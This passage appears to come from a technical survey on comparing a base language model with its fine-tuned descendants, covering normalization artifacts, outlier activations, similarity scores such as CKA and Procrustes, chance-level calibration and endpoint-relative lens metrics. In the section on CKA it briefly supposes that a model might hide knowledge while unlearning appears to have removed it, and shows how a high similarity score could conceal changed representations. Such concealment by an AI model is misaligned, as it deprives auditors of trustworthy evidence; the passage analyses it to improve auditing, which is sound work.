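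How much the choice of output head matters depends partly on how far training has changed its weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) points out that normalization puts every final hidden state on a sphere, which the gains, offsets and unembedding then stretch into an ellipse specific to the model. The paper uses these ellipses to distinguish the outputs of OLMo 2 from those of its second-to-last checkpoint. But the test picks up tiny differences, so it doesn't show that swapping the heads would change a readout much.

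The size of the difference seems to vary by model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the main directions, or singular vectors, of the unembedding before and after post-training. In Gemma-2-2B they were nearly identical. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions that had favoured brackets and punctuation favoured words in Turkish, Korean and English afterwards. This evidence is only suggestive, because singular vectors with similar singular values can mix after a very small change to the matrix. Decoding the same activations with both heads, as Dalton did for Olmo 3, is a more direct test.

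"Subtracting the mean" can refer to two operations. LayerNorm subtracts the average of one vector's coordinates, while centering a dataset subtracts each coordinate's average over many inputs. In a LayerNorm model, an analyst can subtract each raw activation vector's own average without losing anything the blocks use, since LayerNorm would remove it anyway, but in an RMSNorm model the same subtraction removes a component that the model can use.

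*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the division by σ is the one part of normalization an analyst can't fold into the neighboring weights. This division complicates direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating how much an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) contributes to a token's score. The method divides the head's output by the σ from the actual run and applies the unembedding, even though removing the head would also change σ.

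Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the measured effect of removing each head's output from the last state. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect in GPT-2 Small, 58 percent in a copy with ordinary fine-tuning, and zero in a copy without LayerNorm. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap widely, so fine-tuning may not have made the estimates less accurate. Even so, errors this large could easily hide a real change in what a head contributes or produce a false one.

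### One growing coordinate

If 999 of a vector's 1,000 coordinates have size 1, with mixed signs, and the other is an outlier of size 10, then r = √(1,099/1,000) ≈ 1.05. If the outlier grows to 100, r rises to √(10,999/1,000) ≈ 3.32. Ignoring the gains and ε, the size of each of the other 999 coordinates after RMSNorm falls from 0.95 to 0.30, a factor of about 3.2, although none of them changed in the stream.

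If the unembedding gives the outlier no weight, every score shrinks by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising the temperature (the number that divides the scores before the softmax) from 1 to 3.2. For three tokens with original scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16. The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.41 bits, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

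Something close to this happens in real models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's unembedding has directions with almost no effect on the scores, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively into them. In an experiment from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), intervening on one such neuron sharply increased the LayerNorm scale and made the prediction more uncertain, but largely preserved the tokens' ranking. If the unembedding does give the outlier weight, its growth also raises some tokens' scores relative to others, and the effect no longer resembles a change of temperature.

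At the last layer, the flattening is part of the model's actual prediction. At a middle layer, it may be an artifact of the lens, because later blocks may shrink the outlier before the final normalization. A simple check is to decode the descendant's activation again with the r from the base model's activation for the same token. If the two distributions then agree, the models differed only in scale.

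The outlier also distorts cosines. If two vectors share an outlier of size a and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is about a²/(999 + a²). This is 0.09 when a is 10 and 0.91 when a is 100. The table applies the same arithmetic to a base model and its descendant, using their activations for one input:

| What fine-tuning changed | Cosine | Cosine without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outlier, from 10 to 100 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
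| Everything except the outlier, which is 10 in both | 0.09 | about 0 |
| Everything except the outlier, which is 100 in both | 0.91 | about 0 |

The descendant that kept 999 coordinates has a much lower cosine similarity to its base than the descendant in the last row, which kept only one coordinate.

### From rogue dimensions to massive activations

Researchers found that activations in earlier language models are anisotropic. They cluster in a narrow cone, so even randomly chosen tokens have activations with high cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine into one term per coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for 99.6 percent of an average cosine of 0.98.

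Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used the term "rogue dimensions" for the few coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine similarity between tokens, and tested whether they also determine which tokens look more alike than others. When they deleted the top coordinate in XLNet's last layer and recomputed every cosine, the new values explained only 3 percent of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. A cosine in those layers mostly measures something the model hardly uses there, often whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text.

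Some current models have far larger outliers than the worked example. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 open checkpoints run on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation was in the low hundreds for some Qwen3.5 models and 696,320 for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 13,248, in a vector whose median coordinate had a magnitude of 5.

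Training can change these peaks. In a series of Ling-mini checkpoints, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Chen and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Largest activation, base | Largest activation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 13,312 |
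| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | 22,144 |

Instruction tuning left the high peaks in the middle layers almost unchanged and mainly altered the late layers. The base 32B model also reaches 22,144 at another layer, so its fall probably comes from losing a late peak rather than from shrinking overall. At tokens with these peaks, the cosine between the base and tuned models would be close to 1 in the middle layers almost regardless of what else had changed, while in the late layers it could drop because a single coordinate changed.

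In many models the largest activation values occur at the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the share of a set of activations' total squared size that lies along the single strongest direction is at least c/(c + 1), where c is the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 511 others, c is about 1,957 and the share is at least 99.9 percent. The set then looks almost one-dimensional, even if the other 511 vectors vary widely.

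The choice of tokens can therefore change the result completely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's first-token vector is normally about 100 times as long as the others. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives a maximum activation of only 30 to 40 for the same model, and groups it with models in which it takes hundreds of directions to account for most of the variance. This is probably because the second study, which concerns words and their inflections, didn't include the first token.

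### Four scores on 21 models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested how such geometry affects whole studies. They asked how far a model represents different languages in the same way, and applied four published scores to 21 base models from five families, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages:

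- CKA compares how two languages arrange the same sentences relative to one another.
- ANC correlates each coordinate's values across translated sentences and averages the strength of the correlations.
- λ fits one bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian) to each language and gives the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
- ILO looks at each token's five nearest neighbours and measures how much the languages mix there.

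As an outside check, they fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in other languages. The last column below shows the average result. "Dimension" is the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variance, in order) needed to keep 98 percent of the variance, with a minimum of 2. "Random cosine" is the average cosine similarity over 5,000 random pairs of activations.

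| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | Dimension | Random cosine | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 3,477 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1,702 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

CKA hardly separated the model families. It stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, even though OPT was trained mostly on English text. CKA's rank correlation with transfer was 0.14, compared with 0.52 for λ, 0.84 for ANC and 0.90 for ILO.

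Directions with very high variance are a more plausible cause of inflated CKA than the direction shared by the whole cone, the explanation Holmström and colleagues suggest. Their CKA subtracts each coordinate's average first, which removes any constant offset, so the shared direction can't be the full explanation. High-variance directions remain after centering and count heavily in CKA.

The problem with λ is clearer, because the method discarded the directions that distinguished the languages, and the high λ then suggested that they had merged. Before fitting the clouds, the method keeps only the components that hold 98 percent of the variance. In every model with a high λ, this left just two components at the peak layer, out of as many as 5,120 dimensions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language from each set of directions. The probes were right 96 to 99 percent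 of the time on the discarded directions, but only about 10 percent of the time, no better than chance, on the components that λ used.

Qwen3's representations may still mix languages, because a model can mark the language in some directions and share meaning in others. ILO, which uses the full space, indicates considerable mixing. The transfer results also support ILO more than the other measures, though the paper acknowledges that local mixing of languages is close to what transfer depends on.

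### An instruction-tuned model that seemed transformed

The same study compared BLOOM-560M with BLOOMZ-560M, its instruction-tuned descendant. Each value comes from the layer where the score, or λ in the case of dimension, is highest:

| Measure | BLOOM-560M | BLOOMZ-560M |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| ILO | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Dimension at 98 percent of variance | 20 | 2 |
| Dimension at 90 percent of variance | 2 | 2 |

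Two components already held at least 90 percent of the variance in the base model. Instruction tuning raised their share past 98 percent, and the method then dropped all the other components. This may explain part of the change in λ, which, taken alone, suggests that tuning turned a model with little language sharing into one with a great deal.

When a method keeps enough principal components to reach a fixed share of the variance, a moderate change in the scale of one coordinate can greatly change the number of components kept. Suppose 999 coordinates vary independently with standard deviation 1, and one outlier varies independently of them with standard deviation 100. Keeping 98 percent of the variance requires 781 components. If the outlier's standard deviation rises to 222, one component is enough.

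ILO rose by 0.12 in the smallest model, within the range of 0.09 to 0.15 across the BLOOM sizes, whereas λ rose by only 0.02 to 0.07 in the larger ones. Holmström and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can induce sharing in small models. The ILO results support some increase, but not an unusually large one in the smallest model, so most of the jump in λ probably comes from the collapse to two components. Holmström and colleagues ran no probes on BLOOMZ that could confirm this.

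### Remedies and what they throw away

Each correction for dominant dimensions removes information that might be part of the answer:

| Remedy | What it can throw away |
|---|---|
| Subtract each coordinate's average over the inputs | A constant shift that fine-tuning added to every activation |
| Standardize: subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation | Also, real differences in how strongly coordinates vary |
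| Remove the top principal components | Anything the model encodes in those directions |
| Delete the outlier coordinates | Position, punctuation or whatever else they carry |
| Replace a vector's coordinates by their ranks | The sizes of all coordinates |
| Leave out the first token | Changes in how the model uses that token |

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several of these corrections by checking whether the corrected similarities between words agreed better with human ratings. Standardizing worked most consistently. Centering alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions varied too much from token to token. The results of removing top components depended heavily on how many they removed. Using ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing. After correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so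 the apparent decline in quality that earlier studies reported came largely from using cosine similarity.

Standardizing, ranking and deleting coordinates depend on the coordinate system, so they can give different results for a model and its rotated copy. Centering the data and removing principal components avoid this problem.

Good agreement with human ratings also doesn't show that the discarded part is useless. Timkey and van Schijndel tested its effect on predictions only in the last four layers. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the huge activation disappeared. So did the attention sinks, in which heads direct most of their attention to that token. An audit that deletes these activations from its data could therefore miss a change in how the model directs attention.

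Effective dimension and mean random cosine help in choosing a correction. OPT-6.7B has a random cosine of 0.99 and an effective dimension of 3,477, which suggests a large constant offset that centering would remove. Qwen3-8B has the same cosine but an effective dimension of only two even after centering, so centering alone won't help. Neither measure identifies the dominant direction, and effective dimension depends on the threshold. Reporting it at 90 and 98 percent for both checkpoints would have exposed the problem with BLOOMZ-560M.

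Computing a score with and without the correction is also useful. When Holmström and colleagues centered the activations, ILO changed by at most 0.010 for single tokens but by up to 0.127 in a version for whole sentences, so the offset influenced the sentence version much more.

When comparing checkpoints, an analyst must also choose which model's average activations to subtract. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation. Subtracting each model's own averages makes the two sets of activations identical, while subtracting the base model's averages from both preserves the shift. Running the comparison both ways separates a constant shift from changes that depend on the input.

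## Similarity scores and their chance levels

After deciding how to normalize the activations, analysts often summarize the comparison in one number. They usually run n inputs through both models and store the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. They then subtract each column's average and compute a similarity score. Two unrelated models can get 0.80 out of 1 on the most popular score, so the number means little unless the analyst knows what an unrelated pair would get.

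### Four scores

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. CKA treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks and showed that it equals

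CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CCA (canonical correlation analysis) finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. A variant called PWCCA gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of X.

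The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance between two models' activations, X and Y, after rotating Y to match X as closely as possible. It equals the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. Analysts usually scale both matrices to norm 1 first. The squared distance is then 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY and equals 1 for a perfect match.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. An input's nearest neighbours in a model are the inputs whose activations in that model are closest to its own.

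| Score | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, one common scale factor |
| Procrustes, after scaling to size 1 | Rotation, reflection, one common scale factor |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that leaves each input's neighbours the same |

All four measures give a perfect score to a network and its rotated copy. But if fine-tuning stretches one direction to ten times its length, CCA shows no change, while CKA and Procrustes may show a large one.

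Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should ignore stretching. One argument for ignoring it is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible map. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance. CCA, which ignores stretching, also becomes useless when there are no more inputs than dimensions, as in the earlier example with 500 prompts.

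In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) prove that transformer weights reading from an RMSNorm can compensate for a change of coordinates only if the change is a rotation or reflection, possibly with one scale factor. Stretching some directions more than others changes RMSNorm's divisor by different factors for different activations, and no single matrix can undo that. This is a reason to compare residual streams using scores that are sensitive to such stretching.

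### What an unrelated pair scores

To find the chance level of CKA, suppose that X and Y are independent and that every entry comes from a standard normal distribution. An activation's dot product with itself is then about d, the width. Its dot product with another input's activation is zero on average, with variance d. Both XXᵀ and YYᵀ therefore have a large diagonal, and the diagonals match even though the models are unrelated. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up gives about nd², all of it from the diagonal. The squared entries of each matrix add up to about nd² + n²d. So

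CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level. In an unrelated model, an input's k neighbours are in effect chosen at random from the other n − 1 inputs, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' width.

The same kind of calculation works for models that are partly alike. If c is the chance level and t is the score that unlimited inputs would give, the measured CKA is about c + (1 − c)t. For a width of 4,096:

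| Inputs | CKA, unrelated models | CKA, true value 0.5 | 10 nearest neighbours, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.0001 |

With 1,000 prompts, CKA ranges from 0.80 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones. A measured CKA of 0.95 corresponds to a true value of about 0.75, so it does not indicate near-identity.

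The chance level of a similarity score depends on the widths of the models being compared. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for it that amounts to the geometric mean of d/(n + d + 1) for the two models, where d is a model's width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models of width 4,096 score 0.80, while unrelated models of widths 4,096 and 1,024 score 0.64. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the two wide models have more in common.

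These figures assume that activations vary equally in all directions, which real ones don't. If v_i is the variance along the i-th principal component, (Σv_i)²/Σv_i² replaces d. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, this number is close to 1 and the chance level is close to zero. The analyst therefore has to measure a real model's chance level, because the width alone doesn't determine it.

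Debiased CKA removes most of the problem by leaving out the diagonals and adjusting the centering to match. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero, while ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns.

They also compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was just as high when they shuffled the recordings to pair each one with the wrong picture. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI scans.

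*No Free Efficiency* (2026) still uses the ordinary version of CKA, built from the biased estimator, to compare network layers, and it treats a value near 0 as a sign of little alignment. With this version, even unrelated layers would score far above 0 when their activations are spread over many directions and there are few inputs.

### Testing the scores on known differences

A useful score should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to those that don't (specificity). *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested scores for both properties on BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers of width 768.

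A test of specificity compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the layer. CKA did much better and could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from the first model's layers 4 and 10. Procrustes needed a gap of four or five layers to make the same distinction.

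For sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to recognize positive and negative film reviews from what was left. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two seeds:

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at first) |
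|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected the damage. Ding and colleagues summarize this by saying that CKA misses changes outside the top 10 components, though removing 97 percent of 768 components leaves about 23.

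CKA misses such changes because it depends on the fourth power of the singular values. Suppose a base model's activations have one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1, and fine-tuning reduces the hundred small ones to zero. This removes half the variance and all but one direction, yet CKA is 0.995, while the Procrustes similarity s falls to 0.71.

The two tests rest on the assumption that models with different seeds are essentially the same, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues therefore also checked whether each score tracks measured differences in ability. The table gives rank correlations between the distance from a reference model and the gap in accuracy:

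| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | Review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Sentences with numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row, which is closest to a comparison of descendants, covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The copies performed alike on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on tricky ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. All three scores reflected some of this variation even when computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, and CKA reflected the least. None of the three was much use in the last row.

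BERT is small and old, so these exact thresholds are not a safe guide to current models. CKA's weakness comes from its formula, though, so it should appear wherever a few directions dominate. Procrustes is a reasonable default, but Klabunde and colleagues reviewed several such tests and found no score that consistently beat the others.

### Why a high CKA is weak evidence of no change

Safety training may change how a model represents only a small share of inputs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and training gives those ten new activations, unrelated to the old ones but of the same typical length, while leaving the other 990 unchanged. CKA compares pairs of inputs, and about 98 percent of pairs involve no harmful prompt, so debiased CKA is still about 0.98 if activations spread evenly over many directions. An auditor might conclude from this that training barely changed the model,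 even though it completely replaced the representation of harmful requests.

Computing the score separately on harmful prompts is the obvious control, but it requires many harmful prompts and the debiased version of CKA. With ten prompts and a width of 4,096, the chance level of ordinary CKA is 0.998.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget, proves that slightly stretching some coordinates moves CKA only slightly away from 1, and presents this stability as a reason to trust CKA despite the randomness of training. The stability is useful when the aim is to ignore noise, but a slight stretch might also be the intended result of training, or a sign that the model has hidden something rather than forgotten it.

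CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In work described by Klabunde and colleagues, researchers took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input's activation in one of them. This lowered CKA from 1 to almost zero, although a classifier could separate the classes as well as before. The researchers also changed several layers of a network to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behavior.

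A single point can lower CKA sharply because its squared length enters the score. With 1,000 evenly spread activations of width 4,096, CKA approaches 0.03 as one of them moves farther from the rest. The nearest-neighbour score would typically fall by only about 0.002, because few other inputs had that one among their ten nearest neighbours. In language models, a huge first-token activation present in one checkpoint but not the other could have the same effect.

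Functional tests also cast doubt on similarity scores. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another and measured how well the combined network worked. A version of CKA sometimes deviated considerably from this result, and according to the paper, CKA's values have no intuitive meaning.

### Width, depth and calibration by shuffling

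Chance levels matter most in studies that compare models of many sizes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can look more alike than they are.

The width confounder is the dependence on d/n derived above. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this dependence in trained image models by comparing members of the same family on the same 1,024 pictures. The score a pair had to exceed to beat chance rose with the two models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

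The depth confounder comes from searching for the best match. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for the 12-layer models and 3.5 for the 48-layer models. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with depth.

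Their remedy is to measure the chance level by shuffling:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired activations.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the models' activations for different inputs face each other, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, which unrelated models would exceed at most 5 percent of the time.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as s.

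A CKA of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.74. If the study reports the best layer pair, each shuffle must apply the same reordering to every layer, and the analyst must repeat the whole search for the best pair after each shuffle. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours deep models.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not, because they share a topic and a style. An analyst who samples several tokens per text should therefore keep each text's tokens together when shuffling.

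### Do models converge as they grow?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. For each score, they calculated how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability:

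| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but that the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappears, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 remain. Every vision-language pair was still more similar than chance, so the result concerns only the trend with model size. The trend fell for debiased CKA, which already corrects for width, so much of what remained after debiasing probably came from choosing the best layer pair.

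In a November 2026 study, Murphy and Brostow instead compared the Jacobian-lens directions that promote 1,456 words in 23 base language models. They used debiased CKA to compare how models from different families arrange these directions. They matched layers by relative depth, so they did not search for a best pair.

The score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. In late layers it also rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in model size, with most of that rise below a billion parameters. This is evidence of some convergence in overall arrangement even without the two confounders. This result doesn't contradict the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with vision models and looked at activations instead of Jacobian-lens directions.

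The study's score of 0.78 is far above the 0.002 obtained with shuffled word labels, but much of the agreement comes from the unembedding. The unembeddings alone, with no layers in between, gave 0.64, and models with a trained unembedding but random weights in every layer gave 0.57. The layers also contribute, because after Murphy and Brostow removed the part that the unembedding could predict, the rest still agreed at 0.54 in late layers.

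Procrustes needs a reference too. The same models had a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 in late layers, but shuffled word pairs reached 0.40.

### The right reference for a descendant

Shuffling tests whether two models are related at all, and we already know that a base model and its descendant are. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, and nearly every descendant will reach it, whether its training was trivial or drastic. Calibration still puts the score on a better scale, but it can't show whether safety training changed the model more than chance variation in training would.

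A more useful reference is the expected similarity between two reruns, which are models trained from the same base with the same recipe but different seeds. Suppose a base model and its safety-trained descendant have a debiased CKA of 0.97. If two reruns of the safety training have a CKA of 0.995 with each other, the training changed the model's representations more than changing the seed does. If the reruns also have a CKA of 0.97, the score is not evidence of a larger change than that.

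The reruns used to set the threshold need a starting point that suits the comparison. Ding and colleagues used BERT models with different pretraining seeds, which suited their question. That threshold would be far too lenient for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Independently trained models usually differ much more than those two do, so almost any fine-tuning would count as undetectable.

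Descendants largely keep their base model's coordinates, so an analyst can also compute ‖X − Y‖ directly and then again after the best rotation, a comparison that independently trained models don't allow. If the first distance is large and the second is close to zero, training mainly rotated the activations. A probe fitted before that training could then fail, even though all four similarity scores would be nearly perfect.

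## Measures taken relative to a model's own final prediction

Endpoint-relative metrics measure how far each layer of a model is from the endpoint, the model's own final next-token distribution. Researchers then compare these distances between two models, whereas a similarity score compares the models' activations directly. They use endpoint-relative metrics to study how early in its layers a model arrives at a prediction, and whether post-training changes this. But post-training also changes the endpoint, so a difference between two checkpoints' distances can come entirely from the difference in their endpoints.

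### Ways to measure the distance

Let p_ℓ be the distribution that a lens gives at layer ℓ, and p_L the model's final prediction. A common metric is the KL divergence between them, computed in either direction. *Lngram* (2026) uses KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ) to test a language model with an added memory for short token sequences. In most layers after the first, the divergence was lower than in a baseline without the memory, and the paper concludes that the model comes close to its final prediction in earlier layers.

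Another metric is the settling depth, the earliest layer after which the top token no longer changes. It doesn't measure how large a change is. If the top token's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and another token becomes the top one, the settling depth changes, but a rise from 0.55 to 0.99 has no effect. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports both KL divergence and top-token agreement for this reason.

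Settling can also mean that the divergence from the final prediction falls below a threshold. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each layer and call a token "deep-thinking" if its divergence first drops to 0.5 or less in roughly the last 15 percent of layers. They apply the threshold to the lowest divergence reached so far, intending this to be strict, but that minimum crosses the threshold at the same layer as the divergence first does. A token therefore counts as settled even if its divergence rises again in later layers. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, require the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer. For a token with divergences of 0.65, 0.40, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0 over six layers, the first definition gives a settling depth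 of 2 and the second gives 5.

Such reversals are common enough to matter. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a tuned lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The lens ranked the correct next token first at some layer for 47 percent of them, but at the last layer for only 39 percent. For about 8 percent of all tokens, the correct answer ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last.

Another option is the cosine between a layer's activation and the last layer's activation. It needs no lens, but a few large coordinates can dominate it, and it too depends on the last layer. Suppose two models have the same activation, (1, 0), at some layer. If their last-layer activations are (1, 0.5) and (1, 2), the cosines are 0.89 and 0.45.

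### One layer, two endpoints

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose two models with a two-token vocabulary both decode to (0.6, 0.4) at some layer, but model A's final prediction is (0.7, 0.3) and model B's is (0.99, 0.01).

| Measure, in nats where it has a unit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(layer ‖ endpoint) | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| KL(endpoint ‖ layer) | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.01 | 0.14 |
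| Difference in top token between layer and endpoint | none | none |

KL(layer ‖ endpoint) differs by a factor of about 50 between the models, although their layers are identical. B's value is large because of the second token, which has probability 0.4 at the layer and 0.01 at the endpoint, and so contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.48 nats. The first token contributes −0.30 nats.

The direction of the divergence determines how much a confident endpoint distorts the result. If B ended at (0.999, 0.001), KL(layer ‖ endpoint) would rise to 2.09 nats and keep growing without limit as the second token's probability approached zero. KL(endpoint ‖ layer) would rise only to 0.50 nats and approach a maximum of 0.51 as B became certain of the first token.

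B's larger distance correctly reflects that its layers after this one change the prediction more than A's do. It becomes an artifact when an analyst attributes it to this layer and concludes that B has less information here or has not yet settled on a token, even though B's final token already leads by the same margin as A's.

For some purposes, the model's own final prediction is the right reference. Early exit saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer, and an engineer who wants to use it needs to know how much that would change the particular model's output. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B converged on their final output at later layers than the base model did, and that continued pretraining also made early exit less reliable. These findings are useful for understanding early exit, but as evidence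 that post-training altered the middle layers, they have the same weakness as the KL values for A and B.

A model's final prediction can plausibly change while its middle layers stay much the same. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which covers models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, found that fine-tuning left the layers between 20 and 80 percent of depth fairly stable, while the final layers were much more sensitive.

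### Post-training usually sharpens the endpoint

Post-training tends to sharpen a model's final prediction, so KL divergence to that prediction will tend to make post-trained models look as if they settle late. If post-training instead sharpened or flattened final predictions at random, the error would partly cancel over many models.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured sharpness by the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or effectively the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Base models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families had branching factors about two to five times those of their post-trained versions. At the start of a reply, post-training could lower the branching factor by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2 (about 2.5 to 0.2 nats of entropy).

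Part of this sharpening depends on the text rather than the weights. Yang and colleagues gave the post-trained models their chat templates, and found that a base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when its reply began with words typical of an assistant. An analyst therefore can't assume that a checkpoint's sharpness is fixed.

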